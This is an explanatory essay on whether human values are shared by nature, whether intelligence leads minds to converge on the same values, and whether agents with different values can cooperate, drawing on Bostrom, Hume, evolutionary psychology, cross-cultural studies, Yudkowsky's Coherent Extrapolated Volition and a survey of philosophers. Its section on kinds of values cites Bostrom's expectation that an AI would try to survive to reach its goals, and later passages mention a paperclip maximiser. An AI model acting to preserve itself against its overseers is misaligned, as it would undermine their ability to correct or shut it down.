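# Would Intelligent Minds Share Human Values, and Can They Cooperate If They Do Not?

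## What would it mean for two minds to share values?

In the everyday sense, two minds share values when they care about the same things. This definition is too loose to test the common assumption that all humans share at least their basic values, or the further assumption some people make that any intelligent being would share them, including an alien or an artificial one. For example, two people, Ann and Ben, might be in the water beside a lifeboat with room for one more. Both value survival above everything else at that moment and would describe what they want in the same words, but this shared value puts them in direct conflict because only one of them can board.

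The seventeenth-century English philosopher Hobbes observed that two people who desire the same thing become enemies if they cannot both enjoy it. Kant made the same point in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a joke about Francis I, who pledged to want whatever his rival Charles V wanted, when both of them wanted Milan.

In a passage of *De Officiis* reprinted in Futility Closet's *Decisions* (2024), Cicero imagines a shipwreck that goes differently, in which two wise men have one small plank between them. The plank should go to the man whose life is worth more, for his own sake or for his country's. If their lives are worth the same, one still yields without a contest, as if they had drawn lots. Cicero's men are in the same danger as Ann and Ben but differ from them in what they want.

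### Kinds of values, and what intelligence is

An agent is anything that acts to reach goals, such as a person, an animal, a company, or perhaps a computer program. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. The seat in the lifeboat has only instrumental value for Ann because she wants it to stay alive, which is a final value for her, as it is for most people. Another swimmer might want the seat because she has to reach the shore to bring medicine to her son. If she would die content once he had it, her own survival is instrumental too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expected that a machine that placed no final value on its own survival would often still try to survive, because it would need to in order to achieve its goals. An observer who sees two agents pursue the same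 thing therefore learns little about their final values.

A self-regarding value is about the agent's own situation. One example is "I want to live", where "I" refers to whoever says it. Ann and Ben can both hold this value and still compete, because each wants a different person to live. If Ben's strongest wish were instead that Ann should live, they would have no reason to compete.

In this debate, intelligence means skill at finding actions that achieve an agent's goals across many situations. Bostrom defines it as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and deliberately leaves out wisdom and kindness. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side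 on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner.

Some philosophers prefer a thicker definition, on which an agent with unreasonable ends does not count as intelligent or rational. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, objects that what we call such an agent makes no difference to what it can do. Also, if good values are part of the meaning of "intelligent", then the claim that intelligent minds have good values is true by definition, and we learn nothing about minds from it.

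### Ranking outcomes

A utility function is a ranking of outcomes with numbers attached. More exactly, it is a function *u* that gives every outcome a number, such that *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*. The lifeboat has three outcomes that matter, and Ann and Ben might rank them like this:

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the seat and Ben drowns | 10 | 2 |
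| Ben takes the seat and Ann drowns | 2 | 10 |
| The boat capsizes and both drown | 0 | 0 |

Ann would rather Ben lived than nobody did, so she gives the second row a 2 and the third a 0.

So far only the order of the numbers matters, so Ann could replace 10, 2 and 0 with 100, 99 and 5 without changing anything. The spacing between them matters once outcomes are uncertain. The standard method is to multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results to get an expected utility. The agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose that a struggle would leave Ann with the seat 40% of the time, Ben with it 40% of the time, and the boat upside down the remaining 20%. For Ann the struggle is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. Giving way is worth 2, so she would rather fight than yield. Drawing lots is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she would rather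 draw lots than fight. Ben's sums come out the same, so both prefer to draw lots even though each wants the seat.

Whoever loses the draw still faces a choice between 2 for giving way and 4.8 for fighting, so the arrangement works only if something holds the loser to it. Cicero's wise men do not have this problem, because each outcome is worth the same to both men. Each might assign 10 to the survival of the more valuable man, 6 to the survival of the other and 0 to the loss of both. If their lives are of equal worth, neither man minds which of them lives, so the loser of a draw has no reason to go back on it.

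People fit this model imperfectly. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* surveys what 22 writers on AI safety had said about the nature of human values up to early 2019, and finds theories that contradict one another. One of the writers, Kaj Sotala, complains that a utility function deals badly with inner conflict, does not represent values that change, and gives no guidance on how to extend old values to new situations. Another, Stuart Armstrong, argues that behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent values, because the observer must also infer how well the agent plans. A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Utility functions are still useful for defining exactly what agreement would be, even when nobody can write down a real person's utilities.

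### Whose pleasure?

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, separates two things that people may mean by a shared value. You and I may both value pleasure highly in the sense that you value yours and I value mine. That gives neither of us any reason to help the other, and it would make no difference to me if you lost interest in pleasure and took up croquet. Or we may both value *my* pleasure, which makes you my ally. Grace compares the difference to one in economics. A person gains a lot by trading with the rest of the world economy, but would gain far more if everyone else in it wanted above all to please that person.

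Two agents who each value their own pleasure have columns in the table that mirror each other, while two agents who both value the same agent's pleasure have columns that match. People who hope to give a machine human values generally want matching columns. They want the machine to care about the pleasure of humans, rather than crave its own pleasure as humans crave theirs.

### Words, rankings and reflection

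People also use "sharing values" for three different degrees of agreement. Two agents agree in words when they endorse the same statement. They agree in ranking when they would put outcomes in the same order today. They agree on reflection when they would rank outcomes alike after revising their values with more facts, arguments and time.

Agreement in words is the easiest kind to find, but it guarantees the least about whether two minds want the same things. Kant granted that every finite rational being wishes to be happy, but he called happiness "only a general name" because what it consists in depends on each person's own feelings. Hobbes had made a similar distinction a century earlier in *Leviathan*. He thought that everyone has the same passions, but that the things people desire, fear and hope for vary with their constitution and upbringing.

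Two sisters have a gravely ill father, and both say they want what is best for him. One ranks hospital treatment above care at home and the other ranks home first, so they agree in words but disagree in ranking. The first sister may believe that treatment will give him two more years. If a doctor convinces her that it will give him two painful weeks, she may change her mind. The sisters would then agree on reflection, and their disagreement would have been about means rather than final values. But they might still disagree after hearing the doctor, because one thinks any week of life is worth having and the other thinks weeks like those are not. Someone who heard only their argument could not tell which kind of disagreement it was.

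Conversely, people who agree now may disagree later. Armstrong describes a person who does not want to live past a hundred but who will predictably want, every year, to live another year. Suppose two sixty-year-old friends both have these wishes, so that their rankings match today. Neither can still hold both wishes at a hundred, and one may drop the limit while the other keeps it.

Some writers treat agreement on reflection as the only kind that matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI safety, has suggested that what is good is what people would want if they had perfect knowledge and self-control and could consider every option and argument. Nobody has ever been in that condition, so any claim about what people would value on reflection is an extrapolation from the modest amount of reflection people have done so far.

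### Three claims

People who accept one of three claims about shared values often take the other two for granted. The human-nature claim is that human beings share their values by nature, so the differences between cultures and individuals are superficial. The convergence claim is that sufficiently intelligent minds come to hold the same final values, whatever values they start with. The dependence claim is that agents can cooperate only if they share values. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

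Suppose that evolution gave all humans the same basic concerns, and that minds with a different origin have different concerns, however clever they are. Suppose also that humans and these other minds trade peacefully because both sides do better by keeping their contracts. In that world, only the human-nature claim is true. Bostrom's picture of the space of possible minds fits the first supposition. He writes that all human minds sit in one small, tight cluster within that space, so even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who may seem very far apart, are close together.

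Now suppose that great intelligence does lead every mind to the same final values, but that humans fall far short of the level required. Their final values differ deeply and by nature, but they still get along by obeying the same laws, property rights and procedures. In this case the convergence claim is true and the others are false.

The world is grimmer if only the dependence claim holds. People's values differ by nature, and brilliant minds differ in their values as much as dull ones do. Every bargain between agents with different values fails as soon as one of them can profit by cheating, so cooperation exists only in isolated groups of agents who happen to want the same thing.

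The combination of claims a person accepts affects how much danger they should expect from powerful minds. Someone who accepts the dependence claim but rejects the convergence claim has to expect serious trouble from any powerful mind that did not start out with human values. Rejecting the dependence claim allows a person to worry less about such a mind. The clearest example is the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, that a mutually acceptable law matters more than agreement on values.

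Arbital gives two examples of the belief that every AI must end up with the same goal, and they fall on opposite sides of Grace's distinction. In the first, any AI turns out to pursue only its own survival. In the second, even an AI built to make paperclips reflects on that goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life. Both are versions of the convergence claim, but only the second would give intelligent minds a common cause. If the first were true, they would be in the same position as Ann and Ben.

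### Who has held the convergence claim, and who has denied it

The convergence claim mostly serves as a background assumption. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes its everyday form, in which we like to think that intelligent agents will share certain beliefs and motivations, and that wisdom and benevolence will come with intelligence.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans, because it is grounded in pure reason rather than human nature. He did not think that every rational being obeys the moral law, since humans understand it but their inclinations can keep them from obeying it. He also distinguished moral reason from skill. A person who wants bread can work out how to build a mill without arriving at a moral law. The moral law Kant ascribed to every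 rational being may therefore depend on a faculty that intelligence, in the narrow sense, does not include.

Hume had already rejected the foundation of such a view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that morals move people to act and reason alone does not, so the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason". In a 1740 letter to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, he wished he could avoid concluding that morality concerns only human nature and human life. He thought that reason would be the same in all rational beings, but that only experience could show whether their sentiments were the same, and we have no experience of beings superior to us.

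In the AI literature, Bostrom sides with Hume. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final value, although he adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in that position from four directions, including moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.

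According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AIs to be essentially human in character because engineers will develop them through neuroscience. This differs from the convergence claim. A machine modelled on the human brain might well have human values, but they would come from the brain it was modelled on rather than from its intelligence.

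## Do human beings share their values by nature?

The main argument for a shared human nature comes from genetics. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) pointed out that no two people except identical twins have the same genes, yet almost everyone has two lungs, one stomach and ten fingers in the usual places. They argued that evolution allows plenty of variation in small details but very little in the design of complicated parts, and that this holds for the mind as well as the body. If they are right, the basic machinery of fear, anger and jealousy should be much the same in everyone.

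### Why complicated machinery is common to everyone

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives to reproduce. Some adaptations, such as the ability to digest milk that evolved in milk-drinking cultures, need only one gene. A complex adaptation, such as the eye or the system that produces fear, has many parts that work only together and needs hundreds or thousands of genes.

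Sexual reproduction tends to break up such a set of genes. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a combination that works in the mother may fail in the child unless the father supplies the missing genes. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an adaptation that requires six genes, each carried by 10% of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Because the genes so rarely occur together, they bring almost no advantage and do not spread. If 90% of the population carried each gene, about 53% of individuals would have the full set, and at 99% about 94% would. A complex adaptation is therefore reliable only when nearly everyone has the genes for it.

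Such an adaptation has to build up one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once most of the population has A, a gene B that works only alongside A becomes useful too, and so on. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that B could spread even if only 20% of the population had A, provided it did no harm in everyone else, though its advantage would be a fifth as large. This seems right for a pair of genes, but if a gene needed five others, each present in 20% of the population, only about one individual in 3,000 would have all five.

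Tooby and Cosmides conclude that human beings do not come in fundamentally different psychological kinds, apart from differences of sex and age. Men and women carry nearly all the same genes, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between two designs that are latent in everybody. Ethnic groups are not separate kinds either. Tooby and Cosmides cite figures showing that 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same race, and 7% between races. The average genetic difference between two neighbours in a Swiss village is about 12 times the difference between the Swiss average and the Peruvian average.

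Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is more advantageous when fewer individuals have it. A few aggressive "hawks" can prosper among peaceful "doves", but hawks do badly when most of their rivals are hawks, so both types can persist. Tooby and Cosmides accept that such mixtures exist but doubt that large sets of differing genes produce them, because reproduction would break up the sets. They expect that everyone is born able to develop into either type. But a single gene could make one type more likely, so people may differ by nature in how aggressive they are within a shared design.

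Yudkowsky also cites Donald E. Brown's list of traits so common across cultures that anthropologists hardly bother to report them. Nobody would be surprised if a newly discovered tribe told stories, made promises, kept secrets and became sexually jealous.

### What the argument leaves open

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology, the evolved machinery, from the manifest psychology that this machinery produces in a particular life. For example, every healthy child has the capacity for language, but one grows up speaking Finnish and another Tamil. A person's final values are part of manifest psychology, so the genetic argument does not directly show that people share them.

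People may share a motive but differ in its strength. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has the same mechanism for aggression but that some people inherit a "shorter fuse". They trace most such inherited differences to disease. A parasite that has adapted to one person's proteins can easily infect anyone with the same proteins, so evolution favours chemical variety. They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot move into the other two, although human occupants would find all three alike. As a side effect, this chemical variety produces small differences in almost every psychological trait.

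People with the same motives can rank them differently because of a small difference in how strong each motive is. Suppose that two brothers both love their mother and long to travel, and that she falls ill the week before they are due to sail. One gives her care a weight of 6 and the voyage a weight of 4, and the other reverses those weights. The first brother stays and the second sails, even though they have the same motives.

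Experience also affects what a motive is directed at and when it operates. Tooby and Cosmides describe a universal mechanism for sexual jealousy, but a person whose partner never gives cause for suspicion may never feel jealous. They think a mind that becomes aggressive where others pick on the passive, and peaceful where others punish aggression, would be advantageous. Two people with the same innate psychology could then grow up with opposite attitudes to violence.

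The scope of a motive can vary too. Even if all people tend to care for their own, they can differ over who counts as their own. And many of the motives that evolution has probably made universal are self-regarding, such as the jealousy of two men over the same woman.

Z. M. Davis, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, noted that the features all humans share are of little use for settling arguments between them, because no human could hold a moral view that was really contrary to human nature. Davis accepted that people are almost identical compared with the full range of possible minds, but thought the variation among them was still enormous from a human point of view.

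### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

The best-known direct test of moral universals comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the idea that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, some of them evolved and some invented. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to distinguish seven solutions:

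| Problem | Behaviour that helps to solve it | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Helping kin | Family values |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging favours without being cheated | Reciprocating | Reciprocity |
| Settling a contest by a show of strength | Being brave | Bravery |
| Settling a contest by giving way | Deferring to superiors | Respect |
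| Dividing something that several people want | Sharing disputed resources | Fairness |
| Deciding who keeps a thing | Respecting prior possession | Property rights |

They predicted that people in every culture would regard all seven behaviours as good, and checked this against ethnographic records, which are accounts of each society written by anthropologists and other observers. The 60 societies came from six regions of the world, and the researchers chose them to reduce the chance that one society had picked up its morals from another.

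In a passage from his book *Inheritance*, quoted in Vridar's *universals of morality without god* (2024), Whitehouse reports that the team found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours in 3,460 relevant paragraphs from 400 documents. In 961 of them, the people concerned judged the behaviour good. The exception came from a remote island in Micronesia and involved stealing openly. ScienceAlert also reported 962 observations and one exception. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region.

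This is strong evidence that no society regards helping relatives or returning favours as bad in general. It is weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values, because 962 judgements from 60 societies average only about 16 per society, spread over seven behaviours. If a society's records do not mention one of the seven, we cannot tell whether its members lacked the value or the observer did not write about it.

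The categories are also broad. Curry and colleagues count both seeking revenge and making amends as forms of reciprocity. Two societies could both approve of reciprocity even if one answers a killing with another killing and the other accepts payment from the killer's family.

Curry and colleagues also looked only at cooperation. A review article, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, objects that their theory neglects disgust. Moral foundations theory, a rival account, includes purity among its five basic moral concerns, alongside care, fairness, loyalty to the group and respect for authority. Curry and colleagues leave purity out because nobody has explained how it relates to cooperation. That may be a good reason to exclude it, but the count of 961 out of 962 then covers only part of what people moralise about. Rules about food, sex and the body could vary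 widely without affecting the count.

### Approving of the same things and ranking them differently

People can agree that seven things are good and still disagree about which matter more. Suppose an official must hire either his brother or a better-qualified stranger. In one society his neighbours might despise him for failing his family if he hired the stranger, and in another they might prosecute him for favouring his brother, although both societies approve of helping kin and of fairness.

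Curry and colleagues recognise such conflicts. They expect people to condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. They also expect people to approve of disobedience only when it serves a larger good, as when an employee defies her boss to report a crime. The Micronesian exception would fit this pattern if the islanders admired open theft as a show of courage. But the principle does not help much with the official, because someone has to decide whether the family or the public service is the larger form of cooperation.

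In a simple model, people who agree on seven goods can still disagree about how to rank most pairs of outcomes. Suppose that each good is either present or absent in an outcome, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes and 8,128 pairs to compare. Suppose also that everyone prefers an outcome that has all the goods of another and at least one more. In the pairs this settles, each good is in both outcomes, in neither, or only in the better one. That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, but in 128 of them the two outcomes are identical. Subtracting those leaves 2,059 pairs, or about 25% of the total. In the other 6,069 pairs, each outcome has a good that the other lacks, so people can rank the two in opposite ways.

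*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) makes the same point about evolved moral intuitions in general. It describes them as an approximate partial ordering, meaning that they rank some outcomes against each other but not others. They clearly count against incest and the killing of all humans, and in favour of fairness. On this view, human nature rules out many utility functions, such as that of a machine that maximises only paperclips, but is still compatible with many others.

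The count also includes self-regarding values. If two villages were at war and each praised the men who fought for it, an anthropologist would record two judgements in favour of helping one's group and no exceptions, even though the villages want different sides to win.

### Where societies differ

Curry and colleagues also review earlier comparisons between cultures. They present these as support for their theory, and on the whole they are. In a survey of ten foraging societies, for instance, all ten favoured helping kin. But several of the figures, most of which come from a standard set of societies that anthropologists use for comparisons, also show how much societies vary in the strength and scope of a value:

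| What researchers looked for | Societies where they found it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderate loyalty to the local community | 77 of 83 | 93% |
| At least moderate loyalty to the wider society | 60 of 84 | 71% |
| Middling to high loyalty within ethnic groups | 45 of 86 | 52% |
| A rule that prescribes revenge | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| Vengeance by a kin group as legitimate | 90 of 168 | 54% |
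| Vengeance by a kin group as a moral duty | 38 of 168 | 23% |

Different researchers used different scales, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Still, loyalty to the local community is nearly universal, while loyalty to larger groups is much less common. In 38 societies, a man whose brother has been murdered may have a moral duty to join in avenging him, while in 78 others the researchers did not find that vengeance by relatives was legitimate.

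These societies may still share the same final values. Where there are no courts or police, a family that never takes revenge may be an easy target, so its members may value revenge only because it keeps them safe. They might give it up within a generation if a reliable court opened nearby. But people can also come to want revenge for its own sake, even if they die for it. We cannot tell from a table of customs how many people in each society want revenge for its own sake and how many want it only for safety.

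### Differences between individuals

Behaviour geneticists study why members of the same society differ, often by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in generosity, for example, than fraternal twins are, genes probably account for some of the variation in generosity. A trait's heritability is the proportion of its variation in a population that genetic differences account for.

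Tooby and Cosmides argue that high heritability is usually a sign that a trait is not a deep part of human nature. Genes cause people to have legs, but the heritability of leg number is zero because almost everyone is born with two. Selection tends to remove variation in the traits that matter most for reproduction, until everyone has the same version. A twin study of values can therefore show that some people inherit a stronger tendency to generosity than others, but it cannot detect a capacity for generosity that everybody has. Evidence that genes influence people's values would not refute the idea of a shared design either, because Tooby and Cosmides expect inherited variation in nearly every psychological trait.

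Some people may lack part of the mental machinery that others share. Yudkowsky allows that a single mutation can disable a complex adaptation, and a commenter on his essay mentions face blindness, the inability to recognise faces, which he says may affect 2% of people. It went largely unnoticed because those who have it learn to hide it. Psychopathy may be a similar gap in motivation. Psychologists use the term for a lasting pattern of callousness with little guilt or empathy, and some people who fit the description are intelligent and plan well. They can work out what will hurt another person without being moved by it. Within the human range, at least, intelligence does not guarantee concern for others, but this does not settle whether far greater intelligence would.

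### How deep do the differences go?

Phil Goetz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, claims that human values differ as much as values can. He judges people's values by what they do because he thinks people often don't act on the values they believe they have. He says his own final values mostly concern his own well-being. If most people are like him in this, their values are mostly self-regarding, and their rankings will often mirror one another as Ann's and Ben's do.

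The claim that human values differ as much as possible is too strong if taken literally. Ann and Ben are competing for their lives, but they both rank the boat capsizing as the worst outcome. Ben would have to prefer that outcome to any other for his values to differ from Ann's as much as possible, and very few people are like that. It is more plausible that human values differ enough to cause most of the trouble that different values can cause.

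In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that even the differences in values that cause trouble are shallower than they look. He was replying to another blogger, Ozy, who had written that conservatives' values were so different from Ozy's own that about half of the country was, by Ozy's standards, evil. Alexander accepts that disagreements about values differ from disagreements about facts, but he doubts that most people have principles firm enough to disagree about values in this way.

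Alexander's main example is foreign aid. Some Americans say their government should treat foreigners exactly like citizens, and others say it should spend nothing on foreigners. Hardly any of the first group propose moving the health care budget for poor Americans to clinics in Africa, where the money would do more good. Some of the second group still gave money abroad after natural disasters. Alexander thinks that nearly everyone has both an instinct to put their own people first and an instinct to help strangers, and that opinions vary continuously, with a few very consistent people at each end.

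Goetz imagines two men who would each do more for a sick wife than for a stranger, and who each give a token amount to the poor in Africa. One generalises from the donation and decides that we should help everyone equally, while the other generalises from his marriage and decides that those closest to us come first. They see each other as moral opponents, although they behave alike. By Goetz's own test, which is based on conduct, they would have the same values.

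Alexander also notes that opinions on immigration have changed quickly. By his account, half of the liberals who found opposition to immigration incomprehensible had opposed it ten years earlier, and Republicans were 50% friendlier to immigrants in 2002 than in 2010. He thinks both groups had instincts on both sides all along and began expressing different ones when politics made it convenient, not because philosophical arguments changed their minds.

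He admits a few differences that seem fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political question, but she thought it good to create additional happy people and he did not. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times without getting any closer to agreement. He would also accept the extinction of half of all species in exchange for something useful, if those species were obscure snails and sponges, which horrifies some of his fellow environmentalists. These disagreements were with people close to him, yet he was not sure he had any fundamental difference with the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who might have acted on false beliefs about religion and politics.

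Neither writer has the data to settle the matter. Alexander's immigration figures describe whole parties, and a party's average can change because some voters leave and others join. Interviewing the same people for twenty years would be more informative. If their answers followed their party each time it changed course, the values they expressed in any given year would have been shallow. Private choices involving real money would also help. Researchers could give a self-described cosmopolitan and a self-described nativist the same sum to divide anonymously between a local charity and a foreign one. If the two camps divided it in much the same way, they would differ mainly in what they said about themselves. Large and stable gaps would support Goetz. Researchers could also correct a person's false belief and see whether the person's ranking changes, which would begin to show whether the disagreement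 would survive reflection.

Even if Alexander is right, people may not share their values by nature. His cosmopolitans and nativists have the same instincts in different proportions, roughly as Tooby and Cosmides would predict. Most of his examples also come from one country's politics. An American liberal and an American conservative probably have more in common with each other than either has with someone who believes he has a duty to avenge his brother.

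### Change over generations

The economist Robin Hanson, who would rather rely on law than on shared values, argues that human values have already changed enormously and will keep changing. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations. According to Lantz, Hanson lists changes that would dismay people from the ancient world. Their descendants no longer worship their gods, respect their family lines or defer to their elders. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, and care more about romance than about devotion to family.

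Hanson's explanation is that cultures compete, and the more successful ones grow and are copied by others. Farming rewarded obedience and hierarchy, so people acquired what he calls farmer values. As people grew rich over the past few centuries, this pressure eased and they began to return to forager habits, with more travel, art and promiscuity, though they still behave like farmers at work. He thinks arguments had little to do with these changes.

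Katja Grace replied to Hanson that the values which changed were mostly instrumental, and that beneath them is a stable core, such as the enjoyment of happiness. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that anyone can tell which values belong to the core, since people do not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. This doubt is equally a problem for both of them, because if nobody can identify a person's final values, nobody can be sure whether those values have changed.

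Another reply, from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is that people from the past would accept most of the changes once they understood them. An ancient Greek who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits might stop when he learned that there were none. Mowshowitz also expected many ancient people to come to reject slavery. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, develops the slavery example with Aristotle, who defended the practice. If someone could explain to Aristotle why no person is by nature another's property, and he agreed, then he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent the abolition of slavery. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be if they thought the changes over.

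Hanson's view that arguments rarely change values leaves open whether human beings share their values by nature. Slavery might have ended for economic reasons even if arguments could have persuaded Aristotle that it was wrong. The historical record is mainly evidence of what caused such changes, not of whether earlier people would have endorsed them.

These changes happened far too quickly for genes to be the main cause. Yudkowsky estimates that a better version of a single gene takes a few hundred generations to replace its rivals, and 300 generations of 25 years is 7,500 years. The attitudes to marriage and authority that Hanson describes changed in much less time than that, so the same innate psychology must be able to support both the old values and the new ones. If Hanson is right about how much has changed, a modern city-dweller and a distant ancestor may have less similar values than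 their nearly identical brains would suggest. Mowshowitz still sees some resemblance between old and modern values. Asked to imagine a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, he said he would be mostly fine with it, though he was not delighted.

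## Do people agree more when they know more and think longer?

The two sisters with the gravely ill father may disagree only about medicine, in which case a good doctor could settle the matter. If most human disagreement is like this, it comes from ignorance and poor reasoning, and people should disagree less as they become better informed and more intelligent. They would then share values on reflection, even though they rank outcomes differently today. If people, who start with very similar brains, do not come to agree by learning and thinking, there is less reason to believe the convergence claim, which covers minds that have only their intelligence in common.

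### A plan that needs people to agree

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI, assuming its builders know how to give it one. The AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. It should then act on the wishes that people would have in common. Yudkowsky did not want the builders to write a list of moral principles instead, because they might get it wrong.

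Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

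Yudkowsky names several ways that extrapolating a person's wishes can go wrong. The result may be unpredictable (spread). It may contradict itself (muddle), as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Or it may be so far from the person's present outlook that nobody could explain it to them (distance).

When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake now, but not urging it on them. Where wishes do not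 converge, the AI leaves the options open for people to decide later. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely and visibly. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about how much agreement to require, because they might prevent people from replacing them with better ones.

The plan can therefore work despite a good deal of disagreement, but it accomplishes less as disagreement grows. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, has the AI act only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things. If nearly everyone wanted not to be turned into paperclips but agreed on nothing else, for example, the AI would protect people from that and do little else.

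Agreement could also be bad for those outside it. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind after extrapolation, and that the other 80% might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off.

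He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI, and asked what advice they would give an atheist who was building one too. They could not persuade the atheist to build Islam into the AI, so they might ask him to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, far enough that they believe everyone would see that Islam is true. The atheist could accept this advice while expecting the opposite result. People with opposed values may therefore all believe in convergence because each expects the others to change their minds.

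### How professional philosophers divide

Moral philosophers have spent years examining their own values and hearing objections to them, so they are an obvious group to check for agreement. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rows do not add up to 100% because some respondents chose several answers or gave a different one.

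| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should you turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, animal products only 27%, neither 18% |
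| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasant experience 13% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists hold that some duties bind us even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. After more than two thousand years of argument, the three theories have almost equal support among philosophers. Philosophers agree much more about abortion and capital punishment, but many of them share a social background, which could explain the agreement. The survey has no comparison group of non-philosophers, so it can't show whether philosophy made the difference.

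Some of the respondents had also taken a similar survey in 2009, so Bourget and Chalmers could check whether another eleven years of thought had changed their views. Most answers gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals. On theories of ethics, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%, and the share who chose only deontology fell from 23% to 21%, while the share who chose only virtue ethics rose from 16% to 19%. The rest gave a different answer, several answers or none. The three camps therefore became closer in size, the opposite of what we would see if the group were settling on one answer. These totals don't show how many people changed their answers, because those who left a camp may have been replaced by others who joined it.

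The effect of specialising in ethics is hard to isolate. About 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents. Bourget and Chalmers mention an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat as bad. Perhaps the arguments persuaded the ethicists, or perhaps people who already worry about animals are more likely to take up ethics. The same doubt arises in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists with a definite answer believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

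Even trained judgement can depend on the order of the questions. Among respondents who would not push the man off the footbridge, 33% also refused to turn the trolley if they had seen the footbridge case first, compared with 16.5% if they had seen it second. The order in which someone meets a thousand arguments might affect their conclusion more than the order of two cases does, and then Yudkowsky's AI would find a large spread. But Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear order effect in any of them.

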